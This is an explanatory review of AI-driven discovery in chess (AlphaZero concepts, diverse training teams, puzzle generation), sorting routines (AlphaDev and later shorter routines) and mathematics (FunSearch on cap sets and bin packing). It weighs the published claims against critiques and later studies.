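Most directions found this way could be useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them for teachability and novelty. To test teachability, they trained another AI agent on positions that exemplify a concept, and kept the concept only if the agent learned to apply it. To test novelty, they identified the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games and in human games, and kept only concepts that the human patterns did not account for.

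The novelty filter is a stricter test than whether commentators were surprised, but it only checks whether an idea is missing from the AlphaZero network's representation of a sample of human games. A player may have understood the idea without getting to use it in any of those games.

The remaining concepts have no names or definitions, so Schut and colleagues taught each one by example, using a set of chess puzzles in which the concept strongly affects the best move. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

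*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the study, gives an example of what the grandmasters faced. Most players would capture on h5 with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen to c1, which captures nothing and gives no check. Players learn to examine captures and checks first because their effects are immediate and easy to calculate. The queen move's value lies in what it makes possible later, so a player who doesn't already know the idea has little reason to consider it. The preprint also notes that AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions assuming perfect play by both sides, whereas a human player may reasonably choose a move because a human opponent will find it hard to answer.

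All four grandmasters did better on the puzzles after the learning phase. This is encouraging, because world champions have little left to learn from ordinary instruction. But the study had no control group, so it cannot show whether they improved because they learned the concepts. They may have got used to the format, or the later puzzles may have been easier for them. They may also have learned only that the answer tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move, which would help them solve these puzzles without learning any particular concept. A comparison group that studied solutions to unrelated puzzles of the same kind would have helped distinguish between these explanations.

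The improvement could also be due to chance, since all four players would improve one time in sixteen if each were equally likely to improve or get worse. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept.

Schut and colleagues used filters to select concepts that another program could learn from examples. So even if the grandmasters did learn those concepts, many of AlphaZero's other chess concepts might still be impossible for people to learn from examples.

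### What a single AlphaZero missed

*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) gives good reasons to doubt Kasparov's claim that AlphaZero's style "reflects the truth" because it taught itself. Kasparov was contrasting it with other engines, which he wrote usually reflect the priorities and prejudices of their programmers. Chess is too large for AlphaZero to solve, so training settles on one of many good ways of playing, and which one depends on the program's memory, computing power and experience. Separately trained copies even prefer different moves in the same well-known opening.

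Zahavy and colleagues collected two sets of positions that modern engines fail to solve, although people can solve most such puzzles. One, the Penrose set, is named after a puzzle associated with the physicist Roger Penrose. In that puzzle, White looks hopelessly behind but can draw by moving the king from one light square to another. AlphaZero's network rated the position a win for White, and its search changed this to a loss.

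To find out why, they let a small version of AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions.

| How the program trained | Challenge set solved | Penrose set solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Self-play starting from the puzzles | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| The same, with extra exploration | 94.1% | 100% |

The rules and the scoring were the same throughout. The solutions had always been in the search space, and the program could learn them, but ordinary self-play almost never led to positions of this kind. KataGo's weakness against the ring attack in Go had a similar cause. The new knowledge also did not transfer well to other types of position. A program trained on one type of Penrose position solved only 12% of a different type.

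In this experiment people supplied the missing positions. Zahavy and colleagues then tried to get the program to cover more ground by itself. They trained a team of up to ten players inside one network, with an extra input that tells the network which player it is. Nine of the ten receive a reward for winning and another for placing their pieces differently from the most similar teammate. The second reward contains the factor

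1 − (d/ℓ)³

where d is how far apart the two players' average piece placements are and ℓ is a target distance that the designers set. At half the target distance the factor is 0.875, which pushes the players apart. At the target it is zero, so the player can concentrate on winning, and beyond the target it turns negative and pulls them back together. Without a limit of this sort, a program can become different simply by playing badly.

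The team solved more puzzles, including two notoriously hard Penrose positions, than a single AlphaZero trained on the same number of games. The varied team also solved more than its best player did with an equal number of tries, so extra attempts do not explain all of the gain. In fast games, the team was about 50 Elo points stronger than the original AlphaZero when Zahavy and colleagues chose the player for each opening by its results in other games from that opening.

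The evidence against searching with a single objective is mixed. A single objective led AlphaZero to neglect parts of chess that it could have mastered, and rewarding players for playing differently from their teammates recovered some of them. This fits Stanley and Lehman's argument that a search should not keep only what scores well against the final goal. But the strongest player on the team was the only one that didn't receive this reward. It seems to have benefited from varied teammates while pursuing only wins.

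The team also needed a way to tell which of its players was right. Zahavy and colleagues tested it in two ways, first counting a puzzle as solved if any player found the answer, and then making the team choose one player's move without seeing the solution. The team did much better under the first method, because its varied players found more good moves than the program could identify. The experiment loosened the objective but stayed within the rules of chess, so the permitted steps and the contact with the world were as confined as before.

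### Scoring surprise itself

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) makes surprise part of the objective. It trains a model on existing puzzles, then uses reinforcement learning to reward it for new positions whose solutions are unique and counter-intuitive. Experts judged some of the results to be as creative and enjoyable as compositions from the chess literature. However, people selected the puzzles for the final booklet, so its quality partly reflects human taste.

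*Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026) spells out a version of the scoring. A solution counts as unique if the best move beats the second-best by more than 0.5 on a scale of winning chances from −1 to 1. Its counter-intuitiveness is

0.8 × d/50 − 0.1 × v/9

where d is the search depth at which Stockfish first finds the move, and v is the value of any piece it captures. A score above 0.1 passes. A move that captures nothing therefore passes if Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7, while a move that takes a queen needs at least 13. The formula favours quiet moves, such as AlphaZero's queen move to c1, over captures that a player would consider anyway.

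However, it measures what is hard for Stockfish, and only indirectly what surprises a person. The two can differ widely. As the Penrose positions show, people can solve many puzzles that confuse a very strong engine. Human judges are therefore still needed, even when a computer can check the rules of the game, the legality of the position and the uniqueness of the answer.

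## What did AlphaDev find in sorting routines, and how new was it?

DeepMind built AlphaDev by adapting AlphaZero to computer code. Its main task was to find programs that sort three, four or five numbers in as few processor instructions, or as little time, as possible. The programs it searched for were so short that other researchers could check how close it came to the best possible result and whether a simpler method would have found the same ideas. Those questions are hard to answer for AlphaZero because nobody can list all the good ways to play chess or Go.

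These short sorts matter because larger sorts rely on them. Quicksort, for example, keeps splitting a long list into shorter ones until each piece has only a few items, then hands it to a routine made for that size. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* that the routines AlphaDev improved run trillions of times a day.

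### How a processor sorts a few numbers

Programmers usually write in a language such as C++, and a program called a compiler translates their code into assembly instructions, the elementary operations of a processor. Three of them do most of the work in a short sorting routine:

- A move copies a value from one place to another.
- A comparison records which of two values is larger.
- A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison had a particular result.

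The routine first loads the numbers from memory into registers, which are storage slots inside the processor, and writes them back at the end.

The standard way to sort a few numbers is a sorting network, a fixed sequence of steps called comparators. Each comparator compares the values in two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. To sort three numbers A, B and C, a network can compare B with C, then A with C, then A with B. If the input is (5, 7, 2), the first step gives (5, 2, 7), the second changes nothing, and the third gives (2, 5, 7).

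Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues explain in *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries* (2015) that a comparator takes four instructions: one move to copy a value, one comparison and two conditional moves. The best human routines that AlphaDev had to beat were four instructions long for each comparator, plus one load and one store for each item.

| Items | Comparators | Human routine | AlphaDev |
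|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 × 4 + 6 = 18 instructions | 17 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 × 4 + 8 = 28 instructions | 28 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 × 4 + 10 = 46 instructions | 42 |

### The game AlphaDev played

Mankowitz and colleagues turned programming into a single-player game. On each turn, AlphaDev receives the program so far, along with the contents of the registers and memory after it runs on a set of test inputs. AlphaDev then adds one instruction to the end of the program. An evaluator runs the new program on the test inputs, compares the results with the correctly sorted lists, and rewards correctness and speed. For speed, the evaluator either penalises each extra instruction or uses the measured running time.

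Like AlphaZero, AlphaDev chooses its moves with a neural network that guides a tree search. It started without any example programs. Because timing a program is slow, part of the network learned to predict the running time, so AlphaDev had to time less than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

Researchers also narrowed the search with six rules. Two of them exclude illegal steps, such as comparing two memory locations directly or using a register that holds nothing yet. The others mostly exclude redundant programs. For example, AlphaDev must use registers in a fixed order, because renaming them doesn't change what a program does. It also can't make two comparisons in a row, because the second would erase the result of the first.

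Testing every possible input order can establish whether a routine correctly sorts a fixed number of items. The routine's instructions contain no specific numbers, so its behavior depends only on the order of the inputs. Three numbers can come in only 13 orders, counting ties, and a routine that handles all of them will sort any three numbers. A search therefore cannot produce an incorrect routine that passes all the tests.

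The score for speed is less reliable. Among routines without branches (points where the program chooses between two paths), Mankowitz and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.98 between length and running time. But for a routine that accepts up to five items and needs branches, the correlation was −0.68, so longer programs tended to be faster. On a programming contest problem, AlphaDev's 29-instruction solution ran faster than a 13-instruction human solution because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

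### The swap move

AlphaDev saved an instruction in the three-item routine with what its developers call the swap move. After the first comparator has put B and C in order, the other two comparators produce these outputs:

- first: min(A, B, C)
- second: max(min(A, C), B)
- third: max(A, C)

AlphaDev's version computes min(A, B) for the first output and computes the other two outputs as before. This is safe because B ≤ C at that point, so C can't be smaller than both A and B. The table shows what happens with and without that guarantee.

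| Values before the last two comparators | Is B ≤ C? | Standard version | With the swap move |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 7) | Yes | (2, 5, 7) | (2, 5, 7) |
| (5, 7, 2) | No | (2, 7, 5) | (5, 7, 5) |

In the second row, the standard version leaves the numbers out of order, but the swap move makes a worse error by losing the 2 and duplicating the 5. This never happens in the complete routine, because its first comparator turns (5, 7, 2) into (5, 2, 7).

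A line-by-line explanation by the programmer Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, shows where the saving comes from. The last comparator would normally begin by copying min(A, C) into the register for the first output. If the registers are arranged suitably, that register still holds the original A, and the routine can skip the copy:

- If A ≤ C, then A already is min(A, C), so copying it would change nothing.
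- If A > C, then min(A, C) is C. Since B ≤ C, the first output has to be B, and the next conditional move writes B over whatever the register held.

With this arrangement, the old routine and the new one differ by a single deleted line.

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), compares the discovery to AlphaGo's move 37, because skipping the step looks like a mistake. The swap move is easier to understand, though, because anyone can check it with the two cases above, while nobody can prove in a few lines that move 37 was good.

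### The copy move and a different plan for four items

The copy move uses the same kind of reasoning in a network that sorts eight items. One group of three comparators takes four values, A to D, and its second output is max(B, min(A, C, D)). Earlier comparators guarantee that D ≥ min(A, C), so AlphaDev computes max(B, min(A, C)) instead, which saves an instruction.

Suppose A = 6, B = 3, C = 4 and D = 5. The smaller of A and C is 4, and including D doesn't change that, so both formulas give 4 as the second output. The earlier comparators rule out D = 1, but if it occurred, the original formula would give 3 and the shortened one would give 4. The third output is also 4, so the shortened formula would lose the 3 from the list.

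AlphaDev made a larger change to VarSort4, a routine that accepts two, three or four items. The human version checks how many items there are and runs a separate network for that number. Given three or four items, AlphaDev's version sorts the first three. If there is a fourth, it then runs a simplified routine that only has to put it in place.

When AlphaDev optimised for length, its VarSort4 had 37 instructions, compared with 66 in the human version. When it optimised for measured time, its version took about 5% less time. Mankowitz and colleagues call the approach completely different from the human one. That is true of the routine they compared it with, but the plan was already familiar. Insertion sort, a textbook method, also places each new item among those already sorted. The standard C++ library of LLVM, an open-source compiler project, has a four-item routine for data other than plain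 numbers that sorts three items and then inserts the fourth.

### Where the speed-up came from

DeepMind translated AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five items into C++ and submitted them to LLVM in January 2022 (Gelmi, 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*). Klauser (2022) added them to the library that April, more than a year before the *Nature* paper appeared. According to Mankowitz and colleagues, this was the first change to the library's versions of these routines in over a decade.

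The swap move was still in the library in 2026, under the name "partially sorted swap". The five-item routine uses it three times, which reduces the instruction count from 46 in the human routine to 43. AlphaDev had also found a 42-instruction version, but the 43-instruction one led to more efficient C++ code.

DeepMind's announcement reported that the new routines made sorting up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for those above 250,000 items. These figures refer to reductions in running time, so a 70% reduction makes a routine more than three times as fast. The supplement to the paper gives the reductions for each type of processor. These are for 32-bit whole numbers:

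| Items | Intel | ARM | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 51% | 60% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 70% |
| 5 | 71% | 61% | 70% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | No clear difference |

AlphaDev's new ideas can't explain most of the gain. AlphaDev saved no instructions in the four-item routine, and LLVM's new version is an ordinary network of five comparators, but it still sped up about as much as the other two routines.

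All three replaced code that contained branches. A processor starts on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, so at a branch it has to predict which path the program will take. A wrong prediction wastes many cycles, and wrong predictions are common when the numbers are in random order. Conditional moves avoid this problem. Codish and colleagues had shown this in 2015, when their networks ran more than three times as fast as insertion sort once they used conditional moves. Without them, the networks were hardly any faster than insertion sort.

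Mankowitz and colleagues credit the speed-up to both the lack of branches and the swap move, but their measurements suggest that nearly all of it came from the lack of branches. The benefit for long lists also depended on the data. On the Intel processor, sorting 262,144 floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part) became 1.2% slower. Justine wrote a complete sorting program around the new routines and found that it ran about 7% faster without them.

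### What the learning contributed

Mankowitz and colleagues compared AlphaDev with a stochastic search to test whether AlphaDev's learning gave it an advantage. Stochastic search makes random changes to a program, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two, and usually keeps a change if it improves the score. They gave the search at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev.

Starting from an empty program, the stochastic search did not find the shortest routine for three, four or five items. It found no correct program for the routines that accept varying numbers of items. It tried up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev tried at most 12 million.

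When the stochastic search instead started from a near-optimal program, such as a standard sorting network, it found routines as short as AlphaDev's for three, four and five items, and found them sooner. So the improvements on human routines were small enough for random edits to find. AlphaDev's advantage was that it could find a good routine without starting from one.

AlphaDev produced faster routines for sorting varying numbers of items than the stochastic search did, even when the stochastic search had a good starting point. Mankowitz and colleagues think the stochastic search got stuck near that point. But it also optimised for program length, because timing a program after every random change would have taken too long, and length is a poor guide to speed once a program has branches. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of AlphaDev's better exploration from that of its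 better measure of success.

### Shorter and faster routines

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. A month later, Neri (2023) published two counterexamples in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

The first program has 14 instructions and uses a loop. It puts the first two numbers in order and compares the larger one with the third. If the third is smaller, the program swaps them and starts again. The loop makes the program shorter, but the processor may have to execute the same instructions several times.

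Neri's second program has 15 instructions and no branches. It compares each pair of numbers, combines the three results into one index, and uses a small table to look up where each number belongs. It uses instructions such as addition and subtraction with a carry, which are outside the basic set of moves, comparisons and conditional moves. Both programs are counterexamples to the claim as Mankowitz and colleagues worded it, but neither shows that AlphaDev missed a shorter routine in the space it was searching.

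Neri also found that a straightforward C++ routine, which compiles to 18 instructions, ran faster than AlphaDev's 17-instruction routine. AlphaDev's took 6% to 29% longer, depending on the processor and compiler. Neri does not claim to have invented the faster routine, because other programmers have very likely written it before.

### Every shortest routine for three items

Ullrich and Hack (2025), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, settled what the shortest routine is for AlphaDev's basic instructions. Their method involves no learning. It keeps track of what a partial program does to all six orders of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 at once, in these steps:

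1. Add an instruction to a partial program and apply it to all six cases.
2. Discard the program if it has lost one of the numbers in any case, or if some case can no longer be sorted within the remaining instructions.
3. If two programs leave the registers in the same state in every case, keep only one of them.
4. Continue with the programs that have made the most progress, judged by how many different orders remain. A finished program has turned all six into one.

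Ullrich and Hack's method found 5,602 routines of 11 instructions for sorting three items, and none shorter. Their routines start with the numbers already in registers, so adding three loads and three stores gives 17 instructions, the same as AlphaDev's. This confirms that 17 is the minimum if the routine may use only moves, comparisons and conditional moves. For four items, a two-week search found that no routine using those instructions is shorter than the standard network, which is why AlphaDev had not improved on the human routine.

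The method also found its first solutions much sooner than AlphaDev. These times are for its fastest setting, which may discard some of the shortest routines along the way:

| Items | Ullrich and Hack | AlphaDev | Stochastic search from a near-optimal program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds |
| 5 | 11 minutes | About 17.5 hours | About 6 hours |

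Ullrich and Hack used an ordinary notebook computer, while AlphaDev ran on Google's specialised chips. Their often-quoted hundredfold speedup over AlphaDev fits the five-item case, and the speedup is much larger for three and four items.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaDev. Ullrich and Hack designed their shortcuts specifically for sorting, and their method didn't have to place the loads and stores. AlphaDev's method also worked on other problems. Its routine for decoding stored numbers was about three times as fast as the human version, and its hashing routine, used to look up data quickly, was 30% faster for some inputs. Learning wasn't needed to find the short sorting routines, but it may still be needed for harder ones.

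Ullrich and Hack also used their complete list to test how well length predicts speed. All 5,602 routines have the same length, yet the slowest took nearly twice as long as the fastest. AlphaDev's routine ranked 1,494th among the routines they timed, slightly behind a plain C++ version they wrote by hand. It was faster than Neri's routine when each ran by itself, but slower inside quicksort and mergesort, another standard sorting method. Saving one instruction evidently does not reliably make a routine faster.

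The choice of instructions mattered more. Many processors have instructions that return the smaller or larger of two values. Using these, Ullrich and Hack sorted three items with 8 instructions instead of 11, and their routine took about a fifth less time than their best one with conditional moves. AlphaDev could not have found it because people had left those instructions out of its search space.

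### How new the swap move was

AlphaDev's designers did not plan the swap move. The best human routines lacked it, which is fair evidence that experts did not know it. It is less certain that no one had written it down before. Papers by Neri and by Ullrich and Hack report better routines, but neither identifies an earlier program that contains the swap move. But programmers have optimised sorting code by hand for decades, and much of that code was never published.

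Search had already found surprising short programs decades before AlphaDev. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) described a program that tried every combination of a chosen set of instructions in order of length, starting with one instruction. It could test 50,000 programs a second and reached a length of about 12 instructions within hours.

One of its discoveries computes the sign of a number x: −1 if x is negative, 0 if it is zero and 1 if it is positive. A compiler produced nine instructions for this, and clever programmers could manage with six. Massalin's search found four, using the carry, a one-bit marker that the processor sets during arithmetic:

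1. Add x to itself. This sets the carry to 1 if x is negative, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Subtract a second register and the carry from that second register. Whatever it held before, it now holds −1 if x is negative, and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the first register. This sets the carry to 1 unless x is zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

For x = −5, the last step gives 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. For x = 5 it gives 0 + 1 = 1, and for x = 0 it gives 0. Massalin observed that the shortest programs often contain unexpected sequences of instructions.

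The same search produced a six-instruction program that returns both the larger and the smaller of two numbers without branching. This program is a comparator, the building block of the sorting networks that AlphaDev improved 36 years later.

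## What did FunSearch find in mathematics, and how much of it came from people?

Like AlphaDev, FunSearch searches for short programs, but people want these programs for the mathematical objects they build rather than to use as software. FunSearch's best-known results concern the cap set problem, which asks how many points of a grid you can choose without any three lying on a line. Credit is harder to assign than it was for AlphaZero because a language model wrote the programs, but people wrote the code around them, decided how to score them and worked out why the best ones succeeded.

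### Cap sets

A point in the cap set problem is a list of n coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points lie on a line if, in every coordinate, their values are either all the same or all different. For example, (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0) form a line because their first coordinates are all different and so are their second coordinates. Drawn on a grid, this line wraps around from one edge to the opposite edge. A cap set is a set of points, no three of which lie on a line.

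In two dimensions there are nine points, and the largest cap set has four, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). None of these points has a 2 in it, so no three of them can all differ in a coordinate. Three of them could form a line only if they agreed in both coordinates, but then they would be the same point.

Any five points in the grid include three on a line. Suppose they didn't. Each of the grid's three rows is a line, so it would hold at most two of the five points, and one row would hold exactly one. Three other lines pass through that point, and the remaining four points all lie on those lines. At least one of the lines must contain two of the four, which puts three of the chosen points on a line.

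Choosing every point without a 2 gives a cap set of 2<sup>n</sup> points in n dimensions, but larger ones exist from three dimensions on. The four-dimensional case is the card game Set, in which each of the 81 cards is a point and players look for lines. Scientific American's *AI Beats Humans on Unsolved Math Problem* notes that any 21 cards must contain a line, so the largest cap set has 20. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions, where it is 112. Eight dimensions have 6,561 points and about 7 million lines, and the largest cap set found there before FunSearch had 496 points.

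Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows as dimensions are added. They measure this by the number c for which the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly c<sup>n</sup> points. The construction above shows that c is at least 2, and in 2017 Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt proved that it is at most about 2.7551. The lower bound has risen slowly, from 2.2101 in 1994 to 2.2174 in 2004 and 2.2180 in *New Lower Bounds for Cap Sets* (Tyrrell, 2022).

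### How the search works

Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023), who introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, start from a short program written by people. For cap sets it does the following:

1. Use a function called "priority" to give every point a number.
2. Choose the available point with the highest number.
3. Rule out every point that would complete a line with two chosen points.
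4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no points are left, then count the chosen points.

FunSearch can change only the priority function. The rest of the program, called the skeleton, stays fixed. Omar Fawzi (2026), a member of the team, points out in a talk titled *FunSearch* that a bad priority function produces a small cap set but never an invalid one. No candidate can therefore score well by breaking the rule against lines.

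The first priority function gives every point a priority of 0, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking the first point in numerical order. In two dimensions this selects the four points in the example above. In eight dimensions it selects the 256 points without a 2, so the search had to double its starting score to reach 512.

FunSearch improves the function by repeating a cycle. It picks two earlier functions, favouring those with high scores and, when scores are equal, shorter ones. It labels them as successive versions and adds the opening line of the next version. Codey, a Google language model for writing code, then fills in the rest. An evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and discards the function if the program crashes or takes more than 30 seconds. Otherwise, the function goes into the database with its score.

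FunSearch keeps ten separate populations of functions, called islands. Every four hours it deletes the five islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with the best function from one of the surviving islands. A single population could fill up with near-copies of one early success.

In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's announcement, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) argue that the preference for short programs helps the search cope with large problems, since a few lines of code can describe a very large object. They connect this with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, a critical review of FunSearch, Davis (2024) objects that a short program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility. Such a program would take far too long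 to run, and FunSearch's time limit rules it out, so it would be more accurate to say that the search favours functions that are both short and fast.

### The cap set results

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size.

It also raised the lower bound on the growth rate, first to 2.2184 and then to 2.2202. The 512-point set does not give these bounds. Pairing every point of one cap set with every point of another gives a cap set in the combined dimensions, so repeated copies of the 512-point set guarantee a growth rate of 512<sup>1/8</sup>, or about 2.181, which is lower than the 1994 bound.

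The better bounds come from admissible sets, which are collections of strings of 0s, 1s and 2s. Each string specifies which small cap sets to combine, and the conditions on the strings prevent lines from appearing when all the combinations are put together:

- For any two strings, in either order, there is a position where the first has a 0 and the second does not.
- For any three strings, there is a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or where exactly two of them are 0.

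A larger admissible set with the same string length and number of nonzero entries gives a better bound. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that FunSearch could therefore improve a statement about all large dimensions by finding one finite object. This object is a list of strings, so an evaluator can check it, which would be impossible for infinitely many cap sets.

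Davis obtained figures from DeepMind for the best run on one such problem, where the largest possible set has 3,003 strings of length 15:

| Calls to the language model | Strings still missing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,161 |
| 840 | 468 |
| 88,548 | 75 |
| 1,732,100 | 0 |

The search made more than half of its progress in the first 840 calls, then needed over 1.6 million more to find the last 75 strings. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that generating two million programs with an open model would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400.

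They also gave the task to a conventional solver, running 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without hints, the solver completed only the smallest of five admissible sets, while FunSearch completed four. With constraints that Tyrrell had designed by hand, the solver completed three. FunSearch completed the fifth only after the researchers had learned something from its earlier output.

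### What mathematicians found in the code

FunSearch produced a function that built a complete admissible set of strings of length 12. When the researchers read the function, they noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Rotating the entries within a group left a string's priority unchanged. They then checked the admissible set and found the same symmetry.

They had also used FunSearch to make the function easier to read, by subtracting a tiny penalty from its score for every string that had a high priority but did not end up in the set. The new function was longer, but its priorities described the set more closely, which made the pattern easier to see.

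The researchers guessed that large symmetric sets might exist for longer strings too, so they rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets. For strings of length 24, this cut the number of candidates from 3<sup>24</sup>, about 282 billion, to at most 7<sup>8</sup>, about 5.8 million. The narrower search found the set of 237,984 strings that gives the bound of 2.2202.

Davis gives Ellenberg, who worked on the project, 99.99% of the credit for noticing the symmetry. That undervalues the search. Three of five runs completed the set of length 12, and all three found a symmetric one, although fewer than 1% of such sets are symmetric. A short function tends to treat many positions alike, so searching through short functions was much more likely to find this symmetry than searching through lists of strings. But FunSearch could not recognise that the symmetry might be useful elsewhere.

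The 512-point cap set was also easier to understand because a function had built it. The function produced the points in order of priority. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero coordinates, and the last 128 had five. The function also compared pairs of coordinates on opposite sides of the list, and the number of matching pairs helped determine which points belonged to the set. The researchers used these patterns to write a short explicit description of all 512 points. It strongly resembled the Hill cap, the 112-point set from 1973 that is the largest possible in six dimensions.

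### Who contributed what

People chose the problems, and few problems are suitable because FunSearch needs a fast evaluator, a score that rewards partial progress and a single function worth isolating. For each problem, people also had to write a program skeleton and a way of scoring the results. Marcus cites this human contribution in criticizing DeepMind's publicity in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*.

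Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested the parts of the system by removing them one at a time and searching for the 3,003 strings again, with five runs per version:

| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 |
| One earlier function in the prompt instead of two | 1 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 |
| No skeleton, so the model writes code that lists the strings directly | 0 |
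| No evolution, so every prompt contains only the starting function | 0 |
| StarCoder, a free model, instead of Codey | 0 |
| Random edits instead of a language model | 0 |

With so few runs, the difference between two successes and none could easily be luck. The average set size is more informative, and it fell most without the skeleton or without evolution. It is a separate question whether the value of a fixed skeleton shows that limits can help a search.

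Random edits also did much worse, even though the researchers had designed them with some of FunSearch's best functions in mind. After more than 50 million programs, no run came within 240 strings of the complete set. Still, the random edits did better than the researchers expected, which suggests that the skeleton and the evolutionary process themselves account for much of FunSearch's performance.

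The language model matters, but what it learned about mathematics probably matters little. The published code has a one-line comment saying that the function ranks points for a cap set, and the prompts appear to have included such comments. Davis's statement that nobody tells the model what problem it is working on therefore seems slightly too strong. But the prompts left out the skeleton and the evaluator, and they did not ask the model to reason about cap sets. The model contributed what it had learned about how people write code, which made its changes far more likely than random edits to produce a working function.

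Later work supports this. Zhai, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *X-evolve*, built a similar system and found that a more capable model made little difference, as long as it could follow instructions. A hint from people about which coordinates to compare helped much more, by steering the model towards symmetric functions. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), a mathematics paper that used FunSearch to look for pairs of permutations, also reports no improvement from larger models.

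The skeleton is simple, and Davis was surprised that the team had not used a more sophisticated one. The researchers tried letting the priority function depend on the points already chosen, but the results were no better.

### Packing items into bins

FunSearch's main practical result concerns online bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin before seeing the next, using as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are first fit, which uses the first bin with enough room, and best fit, which uses the fullest bin that still has room.

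Here the evolving function ranks the bins for each new item. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved one function for item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100, and another for sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in scheduling research. The percentages show how many more bins each rule used than the estimated minimum:

| Test data | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
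| Even spread, 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Even spread, 250 items | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Even spread, 500 items | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Even spread, 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

All ten runs on the Weibull data beat both standard rules. *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models* (2025) describes a separate implementation that used a different language model and also beat best fit on the evenly spread data.

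The first function avoids leaving gaps that no later item can fill, so it uses a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight. Suppose that bins hold 150 units, an item of size 60 arrives, and two open bins have 78 and 100 units left. Best fit puts the item in the first bin and leaves a gap of 18, which is useless because every item is at least 20. FunSearch's function puts it in the second bin and leaves 40.

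Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, question whether this was a discovery. They reduced the idea to a rule with two thresholds. The rule puts an item in the fullest bin if that would leave almost no space, and otherwise in a bin where it would leave plenty. If no bin meets either condition, it opens a new one. With suitable thresholds, which a laptop can find in minutes, this rule used 0.71% fewer bins than FunSearch's function on the evenly spread items and 0.12% fewer on the Weibull items.

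Herrmann and Pallez also dispute DeepMind's claim that the programs are easy to interpret. The Weibull function subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score, for no apparent reason. They worked out what the function does only by running it and comparing its choices with those of a standard rule. In practice it avoids leaving gaps of less than about 20, but that number appears nowhere in the code.

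Herrmann and Pallez concede that knowing that a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them. The search contributed that knowledge, even if its own rule was clumsy. But they found no earlier research on these particular distributions, so FunSearch did not beat experts at a problem experts had been trying to solve. Unlike the cap set record, the result is weak evidence that the search went beyond expert knowledge.

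The functions also work poorly on other kinds of data. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested ten rules on 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall, and FunSearch's function for evenly spread items came second. FunSearch's Weibull function came last on every dataset. Poor results on other data would be expected, because the evaluator scored each function on a single distribution. DeepMind had presented the functions as tailored to their data, so these findings don't count against the results in the table, but they do count against any claim to a better general method.

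### How important the results were

Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind told *Nature* that FunSearch was the first system based on a language model to go beyond what mathematicians and computer scientists knew. Davis thought its mathematical contribution was modest compared with earlier uses of AI, and asked which other problems the team had tried without success.

FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth rate by 0.0022, more than three times Tyrrell's improvement, so DeepMind could fairly call it the largest advance in nearly 20 years. But the increase closed only about 0.4% of the gap between Tyrrell's bound and the upper bound of 2.7551.

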